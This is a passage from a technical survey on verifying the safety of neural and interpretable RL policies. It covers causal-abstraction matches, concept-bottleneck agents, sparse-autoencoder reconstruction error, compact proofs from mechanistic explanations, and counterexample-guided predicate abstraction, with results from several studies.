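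Researchers usually train φ to maximize this share. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between almost any network and any algorithm for the task. Their theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, no layer loses information about the input, each layer can lead to every possible output, the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and the network solves the task.

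Roughly, if a layer keeps all the information about its input, a sufficiently flexible map can identify that input and compute whatever value the algorithm gives its variable. After an exchange, the map can return activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map has then computed what the algorithm computes, so the match provides no evidence that the network does.

In their experiments, the researchers also found matches in networks that couldn't solve the task, which goes further than the theorem. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With flexible maps, the researchers matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models with random weights. In the four-item task, the most flexible maps reached over 80% on a random network.

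One reply is to restrict φ to linear maps, on the assumption that networks store concepts as directions. In the sentence task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained, as one would hope. But they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model answered correctly, so a linear map may also supply part of the solution. Other research has found concepts that networks don't store linearly, and a linear map can miss those.

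Another reply is to test the map on data unlike its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the match was poor. Their maps did generalise to new examples of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test set is not strict enough. Nobody has found a principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers had the same dispute earlier about probes, and Sutter and colleagues say it was never resolved.

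The objection is less serious for a verification vocabulary than for interpretability in general. A proof already needs a fixed formula for each readout, so nobody can adjust the map afterwards to make an explanation fit. The Sokoban probes are also simple linear functions, and the researchers trained them to predict future moves before using them to steer the agent. Repeating any such experiment on an untrained network would still be sensible. Even a perfect score covers only the exchanges that researchers tried.

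### Policies that decide through named concepts

Designers can avoid having to discover whether an agent uses a concept by building the policy so that it has nothing else to use. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *LICORICE*, write such a policy as

π(s) = f(g(s))

where g turns the state s into a list of concept values and f picks the action from that list. This is a concept bottleneck. An intervention now needs no special map, because we can change one concept value and run f again. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid world chose the wrong action because it had the wrong value for whether a door was open. Correcting that single value corrected the action.

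*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes SCoBots, agents built to play Atari games. A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties, then computes relations such as the distance between two objects. A decision tree picks the action from these properties and relations. In a skiing game, for example, people can see that the agent turns right because it is more than 15 pixels from the left flag. On nine games, SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary neural agents or better.

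The tree for Pong revealed a real case of the vest problem. The agent was supposed to position its paddle by watching the ball, but it relied on the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so the vertical positions of the two are more than 99% correlated. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent's score fell to the level of random play.

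Ordinary neural agents failed in the same way. Standard importance maps for them had highlighted the ball and both paddles, suggesting that the agents were playing for sensible reasons. The researchers could remove the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrain it, and it then played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

A bottleneck makes a bad reason visible, but people still have to notice it. The original SCoBot depended on the wrong concept, but it acted on accurate, well-named concepts exactly as its tree showed, so it would have passed any test of premise 3.

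Designers can also train a concept-based policy to imitate an existing neural one, as Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) do in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*. SCoBots similarly train a small network to choose actions, then convert it into a tree. The design guarantees how the new policy uses its concepts, but this guarantee doesn't cover the original policy, so engineers who verify the imitation must deploy it instead of the original.

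### Leaks and wrong concept values

A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the cart's "near" score is 0.95 for a worker in a vest, 0.6 for a visitor without one, and 0.1 for an empty aisle. The readout counts a score above 0.5 as true, so it is right in all three cases. But if f brakes only at scores of 0.92 or more, the cart again brakes for the worker in the vest and not for the visitor, even though "near" is the only concept it receives.

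Leakage can make a proof wrong if the checker simplifies the scores. A checker that tries only 0 and 1 would report that the cart brakes whenever "near" is true, missing the failure at 0.6. A checker that considers every score above 0.5 would find it. Designers can also prevent this leak by rounding each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it.

Some training methods encourage leakage. An earlier method that Ye and colleagues describe trains the whole policy to minimise

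L = L_RL + λ·L_C

where L_RL is low when the agent earns a high reward, L_C measures errors in the concepts, and λ sets their relative importance. The reward term affects g as well as f, so training can favour scores that carry extra useful information. LICORICE instead trains g only on concept labels and freezes it while f learns to earn rewards. This removes the incentive to hide information in the scores, but f can still exploit any that happens to be there. Some bottleneck policies leak by design. Delfosse and colleagues mention one with an optional layer that passes unnamed information directly to the part that picks the action, and they left such a layer out of SCoBots to keep them understandable.

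The concept predictor g can also be wrong. Delfosse and colleagues mostly avoided this by taking object positions from the game's memory, which is almost free of errors. When they simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others by a few pixels, versions of the agent that used a neural network instead of the tree learned comparable policies in all but one game. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces the game's memory with components that learn without labels to find objects.

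LICORICE learns its concepts from images with at most 5,000 labels per task, while the earlier method used 1 to 15 million. It earned nearly the maximum reward in all five test games. In Pong, the researchers stopped adding labels once the concept error was below 25%. Many of these errors may be small, since a position in Pong can take hundreds of values and only the exact one counts as correct. Even so, an agent can evidently play almost perfectly with many wrong concept values, so good performance is not evidence that the concepts are accurate.

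Labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were also a problem. It mislabelled 13% of concept values in the easiest game and 87% in Pong. Agents trained on its labels earned 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two simple games and less than 25% in the other three. Newer models may label better, but the experiment illustrates how labelling mistakes carry over into the policy.

### Whether readable policies are faster to verify

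Researchers have long hoped that decision trees, short programs and other readable policies would also be easier to verify than neural networks. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes a direct comparison. Each hidden neuron in a formula network computes a logical formula, either an "and" or an "or" of true-or-false inputs. An action's score is a weighted sum of these formulas.

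They trained formula networks to imitate ordinary neural policies on 26 planning tasks, such as restacking blocks and driving a truck along an icy road. They then verified both kinds of policy using Vinzent and colleagues' predicate-abstraction method, with a limit of 24 hours per policy. Some formula networks learned to copy the original policy's chosen action, and others its scores for all the actions. The table gives results for formula networks that took conditions from the task description, such as y ≤ 5, as inputs.

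| Policy | Runs reaching the goal | Runs ending in failure | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula network copying actions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula network copying scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Verification finished for 12 and 16 of the formula networks but only 5 of the ordinary ones. In the two cases with the largest speedups, it took 35 seconds instead of 1,523 and 43 seconds instead of 22,528. Both of those formula networks were safe, so the solver had to rule out every possible unsafe run and could not stop early by finding one.

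The numbers of completed proofs somewhat exaggerate the formula networks' advantage, because for each task the researchers trained these networks with several settings and reported the one with the best verification result, but tried only one ordinary network. Most of the verdicts were "unsafe", possibly because of the policies the networks imitated, so faster verification didn't mean safer policies. Putrich and colleagues found unsafe runs by sampling alone in 18 of the 21 ordinary networks that verification left undecided.

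The choice of inputs also mattered. In an alternative version, each input was a statement that a variable has one particular value, such as "y = 3". The formulas then contained an average of 47 or 65 conditions, depending on the training method, instead of 6 or 8, and more of the proofs timed out. A single condition like y ≤ 5 can replace a long list of individual values, so a vocabulary that suits the task can make a policy shorter and faster to check.

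All of these conditions refer to variables that the task supplies. A policy that takes its concepts from camera images also needs g, usually a large neural network, to compute them. Much of the time saved on f may be lost if the solver includes g, but if it leaves g out, the result depends on the accuracy of the concepts.

### Which proofs depend on the agent's reasons

As in the corridor, a proof needs premise 3 only if it relies on an explanation of the agent. A checker that accepts "the cart brakes when it detects a person" as a rule can't reveal the failure involving the visitor without a vest. Anyone who uses such a rule for a large language model or any other agent needs intervention experiments that cover the situations in the claim, including those where the concept appears without the features that usually accompany it, or those features appear without the concept.

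A solver that has the cart's complete network would check the case of a person without a vest (p = 1, v = 0), find that driving on scores higher than braking, and report the violation. It would report this even if everyone involved believed that the cart brakes for people, as long as their model of the warehouse allows a person to enter without a vest.

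## What a concept-level explanation leaves out

Suppose intervention experiments have shown that the warehouse cart acts on the concept "a person is ahead". The other computations in its network, called the remainder, may still affect the brakes. Premise 4 requires that the remainder cannot change the verdict. Like premise 3, premise 4 matters only when a proof relies on an explanation of the network.

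### Named features, unnamed features and error

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers measure the remainder at one layer. It splits an activation vector a as follows:

a = b + N + U + e

Here b is the autoencoder's constant vector, N is the sum of the active features that the explanation uses, and U is the sum of the other active features. The reconstruction error, e, is the difference between a and the autoencoder's output. The explanation accounts for b + N and leaves out U + e. If 40 features are active and the explanation uses only two, the other 38 belong to U. Labelling more features makes U smaller but doesn't change e.

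Researchers usually report e as a share of the variance in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this figure can be very misleading. Many language models produce a few enormous activation values, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction well gets a nearly perfect score, however badly it reproduces everything else. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

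If the main direction accounts for a share w₁ of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost exactly, the error in the other directions is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported error. For several published collections of autoencoders, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the two errors differed by 2% to 5%. For the newer Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the main direction was typically about twice the reported error.

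### How much behavior changes

A large error is harmless if later layers ignore it, and a small one can matter if they don't. Researchers therefore also replace the activations with their reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure its loss at predicting the next token. *SharedSAE* (2026) defines the share of the loss recovered as

(L_mean − L_rec) / (L_mean − L_orig)

where L_orig is the loss of the unaltered model, L_rec is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_mean is the loss when the average vector replaces every activation vector. A score of 1 means that the average loss is unchanged, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than the average vector.

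*ReSAE* (2026) reports that replacing the activations of four layers of Pythia-1.4B with reconstructions raised the loss from 2.260 to at least 2.398. Even in the best case, the model gave the correct next token a probability about 13% lower on a geometric average. Each reconstruction in that test came from the original activations. Replacement was harder when later layers received activations that earlier replacements had altered, as they would in a model made up entirely of explanations. The best autoencoders also explained less variance than ordinary ones, so explained variance is a poor guide to behavior.

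Even a perfect recovery score doesn't show that behavior is unchanged, because better predictions on some tokens can cancel out worse predictions on others. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), reconstructions gave a lower loss than the original activations, with a recovery score of 1.03. The altered model predicts better, but this means it behaves differently from the one people want to verify.

### Why a small average is not enough

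Suppose the explained part of the cart's network gives braking a score of 1.20 and driving on a score of 1.00. The remainder lowers the score for braking by 0.25:

- explained part only: braking 1.20, driving on 1.00, so the cart brakes;
- whole network: braking 1.20 − 0.25 = 0.95, driving on 1.00, so the cart drives on.

If the remainder can change each score by at most r, it cannot change the action when the margin between the two scores is greater than 2r. The margin here is 0.20, so r would have to be below 0.10. Knowing the remainder's average size doesn't establish that limit. A remainder that averages 0.01 in size could still reach 0.25 in up to 4% of states, and those could be the states in which a person is hard to see.

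Averages also depend on the inputs that researchers measure. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests explanations that describe an activation vector in ordinary language. A second model then rebuilds the vector from the explanation. When fine-tuning shifted the activations moderately, the explanations worked about as well as before. Under the largest shifts, which occurred mostly in a Llama model, the share of variance explained fell by as much as 0.8.

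A cautious proof can allow whatever the concepts leave out to take any value within a known limit. In a state where the margin between braking and driving on is small, the abstract model then includes both actions, which can cause false alarms.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed limits of this kind for GPT-2. They replaced words in a sentence with synonyms and drew a region around the activations that these variants produced at one layer. They then used a verifier to find the smallest δ it could prove that no entry of the reconstruction error exceeds anywhere in the region. They also searched the region for points with large errors, which give a lower bound on the true maximum. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the increase in δ was not just due to a weakness of the verifier.

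Limiting the error in each entry of an activation vector can still permit a large change in an action's score. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 entries. Suppose the difference between two scores is a weighted sum of these entries, with every weight equal to 0.05 or −0.05, and each entry can be wrong by up to 0.1. If all the errors push the difference in the same direction, it changes by up to 768 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.84. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the typical change is only about 0.08. A proof has to allow for a change of 3.84 unless someone can show why the errors cannot all push in the same direction.

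### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation without assuming that whatever it leaves out is harmless. They write a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and they prove that the bound always holds. They use the explanation to choose which calculations the program can skip, and the program replaces the skipped results with the values that would hurt accuracy most. A bad explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, just as badly chosen predicates can cause only false alarms when a solver tests transitions on the real network.

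The researchers tried this on small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention layer and about 8,000 weights. They inspected the weights and found that the network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. They trained 151 such networks from different random starts and wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table gives average results for four of these strategies.

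| What the proof does | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on all 16.8 million lists | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Checks only lists with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | about 2²⁵ |
| Also takes the worst case of some parts separately | 70.2% | about 2²¹ |
| Also replaces two matrices with simpler ones | 61.0% | about 2²¹ |

The second strategy needs about one four-millionth of the computation of the first and loses less than five percentage points. It relies on a proof that if the network is right on certain simpler lists, it must also be right on the full list.

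The third strategy loses much more because it can add up worst cases that never occur together. For example, if two parts of the network depend on the same number in the list, a crude proof could let that number be 5 for one part and 60 for the other. To reduce this problem, the researchers moved the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee was only 34.9%, with about the same amount of computation.

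Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting the free parameters a proof still needs to describe the network's behavior after using the explanation. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer free parameters, partly by construction, since a proof can skip cases only by using structure that makes them unnecessary. The link between the tightness of the guarantee and the quality of the explanation is more informative. Some proof strategies replace a matrix in the attention calculation with a much simpler one, and they gave tighter guarantees for networks in which the simpler matrix was a closer match. For one group of strategies, the closeness of the match accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

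An accuracy guarantee sets a minimum for how often the network is right, but a safety claim has to cover every state the agent can reach. A guarantee of 95.31% accuracy leaves about 790,000 of the possible lists unproved, although the network may be right on nearly all of them.

### Errors that compound

Gross and colleagues identify compounding structureless errors as the main obstacle to larger proofs. An error is structureless when researchers know roughly how large it is but not what pattern it follows. One matrix in their network is a product of several others. Simplifying the product itself caused only a small error. When they simplified each factor separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

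*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula for how this happens across layers:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and tₗ is the new error that the explanation introduces at that layer. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the limit after twelve layers is about 41. The real error could be tiny, because many errors shrink or cancel, but proving a smaller limit requires explaining why they do.

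In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross describes the same difficulty with small, random-looking numbers that average out to roughly zero. They have almost no effect on the network, but proving this in the worst case is hard. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such noise doesn't build up.

### What later proofs have reached

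In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their program builds an idealized network that follows a given explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it then makes the comparison that the cart failed, checking whether the idealized network's margin for the right answer is larger than the most the real network could differ from it. If the margin is larger, the real network must also be right.

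Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to test every pair. Proofs based on an earlier explanation of such networks gave a lower bound of 0% every time. Intervention experiments had not exposed that explanation's weakness, and Wu and colleagues got similar intervention results on a network for which they knew the explanation was wrong. When they inspected the networks for which their own proof failed, they found that many did not follow their own explanation. A failed proof can therefore mean that an explanation is incomplete, although it can also result from overly cautious estimates.

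Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained a layer of 512 neurons in a network that adds numbers modulo 59. The layer approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles. The actual error was 3% to 5%, but they could prove only an upper bound of 48% to 70%, depending on which part of the calculation they examined. Some rectangles are too large and others too small, and the researchers had no computationally efficient way to prove how far these errors cancel.

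In both studies, people had to work out the explanation and write the proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* looks for a way to automate this using a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs several layers from one set of features. The largest part of the work used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The method gave informative limits for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model. When the reconstruction replaced the model's own activations, a score similar to the recovery score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

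Another approach is to change the network to fit its explanation. Gross mentioned projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the noise. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists a forthcoming paper on the subject by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, and describes scaling compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem. Engineers would have to deploy the altered network, just as they would have to deploy a policy trained to imitate another.

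### Technical gap or lasting limit

One view is that the remainder is a technical gap that better explanations will close. The best evidence for this is from Wu and colleagues, whose more complete explanation raised the guarantee from 0% to at least 95% for almost half of their networks. Ladner and Althoff retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder with the verifier's error estimate as part of its training goal, which cut the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, which reduced the error outside it by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% for the other models they tested. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on a single subject area explain about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general ones. Such autoencoders would suit an agent with a narrow job, as long as it never encounters anything outside that area.

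The opposing view is that the remainder grows with the model and that proofs from explanations will stay confined to small networks. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the reconstruction error into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that it can't. As autoencoders got wider, the unpredictable part seemed to stay about the same size, which suggests that adding features won't remove it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work of Gross and colleagues but considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal", and is looking for mathematical explanations that fall short of proof.

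The evidence for the optimistic view comes mostly from toy networks, single layers or average errors. Ladner and Althoff would need regions about five times larger at layer 6 of GPT-2 to combine their results for separate layers into one proof. Even after retraining, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features stay among the strongest when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases.

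The measurements also don't establish the pessimistic view that the unexplained part grows with model size. The unexplained variance outside the main direction was about 14% for GPT-2 and 33% for the much larger Qwen-2.5-7B, but Delisle and Tan allowed both autoencoders only 64 active features per token, even though Qwen's activation vectors are more than four times as long. The models also differ in many other ways. A fairer test would compare models of the same family, give each autoencoder a number of active features suited to its model, and measure the proven limit on the error as well as its average. A safety claim would also require comparing that limit with the margins between the agent's actions, because a growing error does no harm if the margins grow faster.

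## Predicates found from failed proofs

A checker can also find predicates from failed proofs, without explaining the network. It starts with almost no predicates and tries to prove that the policy is safe. If the attempt ends in a false alarm, the checker adds a predicate that separates states the proof needs to keep apart, then tries again. This procedure, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, is the main alternative to a vocabulary of readable concepts, because nobody has to guess which distinctions matter.

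### The refinement loop

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) described an automatic version of the loop at a time when engineers usually designed abstractions by hand. One of its examples is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The goal is to prove that the light always turns red again. Suppose the abstract model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Since green leads to yellow, the model has a transition from "go" to itself, so it allows the light to stay at "go" forever, which the real light cannot do. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes this spurious counterexample.

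Their method finds the point where a counterexample stops matching any real run and splits the group there. There are usually several ways to split it, and the best one keeps the model smallest. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the best split is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, so they used a faster method that finds a reasonably good one. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 10,000 lines of code, the loop found a subtle error after three refinements. Two model checkers without the loop could not handle the design.

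The initial groups came from conditions in the program's text, such as x < y, which mark where the program's behavior changes. A neural policy has weights instead of written conditions, so a checker has to find these places another way. The checker can also apply the loop to the network instead of the states. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) merges neurons to get a smaller network and undoes some of the merging whenever a counterexample is spurious.

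### When the policy picks another action

In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues adapted the loop to neural policies. Their version begins with no predicates and repeats these steps:

1. Search the abstract model for a path from a start group to an unsafe group. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. If there is one, ignore the policy and ask a solver whether any real run could follow the same steps. This is quick because the query leaves out the network.
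3. If no real run could, add predicates about the condition that failed and return to step 1.
4. If one could, run the policy on each state of that run. If it picks the required action every time, the policy is unsafe.
5. If it picks a different action in some state, add predicates that separate that state from others and return to step 1.

The corridor example shows how step 3 works. With "x = 5" as the only predicate, the search found a one-step path into cell 5 that no real run from cell 0 can take. The method then works backwards from cell 5. For x to be 5 after the agent advances, x must be 4 beforehand, so the method adds the predicate "x = 4". Cells 0 to 3 now form one group, and the policy never advances out of it because it waits in cell 3. The proof succeeds even though the checker was not given the policy's waiting position.

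Step 5 deals with a false alarm that ordinary programs don't have, in which the environment allows a dangerous step but the policy wouldn't take it. Suppose a cart stands outside a restricted room that it must never enter. Its battery level c is a whole number from 0 to 9 that stays constant during a run, and every run starts with c at most 4. Through an accident of training, the policy enters the room if c is at least 7 and otherwise waits.

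If the only predicate is "the cart is in the room", all battery levels outside the room form one group. The model has a transition from this group into the room because the policy would enter at, say, c = 8. The solver also finds a real run in which a cart with c = 2 enters, since nothing in the environment prevents it. But at c = 2 the policy waits, so the alarm is false. Vinzent and colleagues tried two repairs:

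- Concretization exclusion separates the state where the policy disagreed from all others. Here it adds "c ≤ 1" and "c ≥ 3", which isolate c = 2. The same alarm can then return for c = 3 and c = 4.
- Witness splitting compares that state with the witness, the state that justified the transition in the model. Here it adds "c < 8", which separates 2 from 8. The alarm returns once more because the policy also enters at c = 7, and the method adds "c < 7". No state in the start group now leads into the room, so the proof succeeds.

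In a task with many variables, witness splitting adds an inequality for each variable that differs between the two states. It also works backwards along the path, as in the corridor, so that the model can track these inequalities from the start.

Step 4 examines only one real run, although another run along the same path might be a real violation. Checking every run along that path would require a copy of the network for every step, which is why bounded model checking was so slow. Skipping this check can delay the answer but cannot make it wrong, because the method reports "safe" only if the model has no unsafe path, and "unsafe" only after running the policy and finding a real violation.

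The loop must also end if the number of states is finite. Each refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group, so the number of groups rises by at least one. There can't be more groups than states, so with N states the loop can make at most N − 1 refinements. In practice, this limit is far too large to be useful, and the method depends on finding a proof long before reaching it.

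### Results on small networks

Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 of the small policies from their 2022 study, allowing 12 hours for each. The table gives the results for witness splitting, which settled three more policies than concretization exclusion.

| Task | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Predicates in the safety proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks | 6 | 0 | 0 | 19–29 |
| Six blocks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 34–42 |
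| Eight blocks | 1 | 1 | 4 | 64 |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 123–128 |
| Truck and bridge | 0 | 3 | 0 | – |

They compared the method with nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, after translating the networks into its input language. They ran six of nuXmv's algorithms, five of which can prove safety in principle, but none proved any policy safe. nuXmv did find a violation in each of the six unsafe policies. It was about 10 to 20 times faster than witness splitting on three of them, but much slower on the truck policies.

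Since nuXmv has no special support for neural networks, this comparison favors the specialized tool. But nuXmv's closest equivalent, which also refines predicates after failed proofs, didn't finish on any policy, so refinement alone was not enough. Vinzent and colleagues also needed queries that each covered only one decision and a solver designed for neural networks. Their method settled seven more policies when it first explored the groups most similar to an unsafe state.

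Larger networks took much longer to verify. In one version of the four-block task, the proof took about six minutes for the network with 16 neurons per layer and seven hours for the one with 64.

Two of the fourteen proofs are also less useful than they look. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, left the sliding-tile puzzle out of their tests because its neural policies never reached the goal. The two puzzle proofs, which needed the most predicates, are therefore about policies that are safe but don't solve the puzzle. The other twelve are all for policies that stack blocks.

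### Choosing predicates with an explanation

Witness splitting ignores why the policy made its decision. Suppose the cart's state also includes a temperature t, and the two states to separate are c = 2, t = 10 and c = 8, t = 30. The method adds "c < 8" and "t < 30", even if temperature has no effect on the policy. An explanation of the decision could leave out "t < 30".

In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023), Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tested this idea with VeriX, a method for explaining the decisions of models such as image classifiers. In VeriX, a set of variables counts as irrelevant if a solver can prove that changing them within a given limit never changes the decision. In the example, the cart still enters when t moves from 30 towards 10 and c stays at 8, so t is irrelevant. Moving c towards 2 stops the cart from entering, so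 c is relevant, and the method adds a predicate about c only.

The limit is a fraction ε of the distance between the two states. A binary search finds the smallest ε at which some variable becomes relevant. In the example, the decision changes at c = 6, a third of the way from 8 to 2, so ε is about ⅓. The point where the decision changes also suggests where to put the threshold. Splitting at 6 instead of 8 would complete the cart's proof in one refinement instead of two.

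The study compared seven methods of choosing predicates on 18 policies, with ten random seeds for each. At least one method settled 16 of the policies. The table shows which method had the shortest average time.

| Variables used for new predicates | Versions tried | Policies on which it was fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the explanation | 3 | 7 |
| All that differ | 2 | 5 |
| The one that most affects the network's scores | 1 | 3 |
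| A random selection | 1 | 1 |

The explanation-based methods were fastest on the most policies, but more versions of them were tried. Per version, they were fastest on 2.3 policies, compared with 2.5 for using all variables and 3 for the simple sensitivity measure. On one six-block policy, the best explanation-based version took about 4,100 seconds instead of 32,000, but on a four-block policy, adding explanations without changing the thresholds increased the time from about 1,400 seconds to 10,000. Run times also varied so much between seeds that small differences in the averages mean little.

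Random choices performed in the same order of magnitude as the best method on nine of the 16 policies. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too small for the choice of variables to matter much. Splitting at the witness generally worked better than splitting halfway or at the point indicated by ε, even though ε looked appealing in the cart example.

With explanations, each refinement caused by a policy decision added fewer predicates, but the loop needed more refinements, and the final number of predicates was usually about the same. On one six-block policy, explanations reduced the number of predicates added in these refinements from 18 to 10, but both versions ended with 38 predicates.

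This directly tests whether explaining a policy's decisions supplies better proof predicates, and so far it sometimes does. But it is an incomplete test of concepts, because VeriX identifies variables that matter to one decision in one state, whereas a concept such as "near the edge" combines values into a distinction that may apply across many states. VeriX also proves its explanations, so the disappointing results can't be due to explanations that misdescribed the network.

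### From possible failures to probable ones

The method described so far treats any possibility of reaching an unsafe state as a failure, however unlikely. In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues extended it to claims such as "the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.3". If the model doesn't specify the probabilities of some outcomes, the claim covers the worst case.

A counterexample now usually consists of several paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit. Suppose the model contains two paths to an accident, each with probability 0.2, for a total of 0.4. This could be a false alarm because one path is impossible in the environment or because the policy would not take it. Even if both paths are real, they could start in different states. For example, one might require an empty truck and the other a loaded one. No single start state then has a risk of 0.4, so the method adds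 predicates that separate the start states. It has to check twice whether the paths can share a start state, first with the environment alone and then with the policy included.

The method can also find its own bounds on the probability of failure. The abstract model gives an upper bound because it contains every real run, and paths that the method confirms on the real policy give a lower bound. The method refines the model until the gap between the bounds is at most 0.05.

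Vinzent and colleagues tried this method on 32 combinations of task and policy. The method finished on 16 of them within 12 hours and four gigabytes of memory. For one four-block policy, it bounded the probability of failure between 0.17 and 0.19. Of five general probabilistic model checkers, only Storm solved any case, and it solved one.

None of these results shows that a policy is safe by ordinary standards. In ten of the 16 completed cases, the probability of failure was at least 0.95, and in the other six it was between 0.17 and 0.41. The researchers had changed the tasks so that chance events, such as a block falling onto the table, could cause failure. Some of this risk may be unavoidable for any policy, but the bounds don't separate it from the risk caused by bad decisions.

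Long lists of unlikely paths were a major obstacle. In eight cases, the method had to collect more than 10,000 paths to explain one counterexample. Long lists were especially common for policies that choose only among the actions possible in the current state, so that the agent cannot get stuck by choosing an impossible one. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) had added support for such policies, which are common in practice.

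### Policies made of decision trees

The refinement loop works on any policy, neural or not, as long as a solver can determine whether the policy picks a given action somewhere in a group of states. Jain and colleagues used it on tree ensembles, in which many decision trees each contribute to the score for every action. They trained the ensembles to imitate neural policies and found that most performed about as well. Verification was often orders of magnitude faster, and the loop proved some ensembles safe within seconds when it couldn't determine in 12 hours whether the original neural policy was safe.

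Another case study is a robot that measures distances to obstacles with a laser and must not drive into a wall K steps ahead. For a safe neural policy, increasing K didn't make the proof take longer, because the method kept finding the same small reason for safety. Predicates chosen for a particular policy and property are most useful in cases like this, where the proof can ignore most of the space in front of the wall.

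The distances in this task are real numbers, so the task has infinitely many states and the argument that the loop must end no longer applies. Any proofs the loop does find are still valid. An imitation can also be safe when the original is not. One neural policy drove into the wall, but the trees trained to copy it happened to turn away at the last step.

Verifying tree ensembles may not require choosing predicates at all. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) represents sets of states with binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs, and computes exactly which states the policy can reach. The method's best version settled 27 of 30 policies, compared with 26 for the refinement loop, and was much faster on most of the larger tasks. On one six-block policy, it took 12 seconds instead of 2,118.

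A counterexample can also help improve the policy itself. *VESPA* (2026) retrains a tree policy on the regions where verification found violations. On one task, it produced a policy with a complete safety proof in 53 of 60 runs. On another, it could not complete a proof for the full length of a run because verification needed too much memory.

### Whether a proof predicate needs to be readable

Predicates from failed proofs have two advantages over concepts. An inequality such as c < 7 has an exact meaning and needs no readout that could miss a case. It also enters the proof because the policy's behavior made it necessary, so it can involve something a person might not suggest. A safety officer thinking about a restricted room would probably suggest "near the door" or "door open" rather than battery level.

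People still have to supply the claim predicates. The 2026 version begins with the unsafe condition as its only predicate, and people also supply the start condition. The proof predicates that the loop adds can be obscure without making the proof less reliable.

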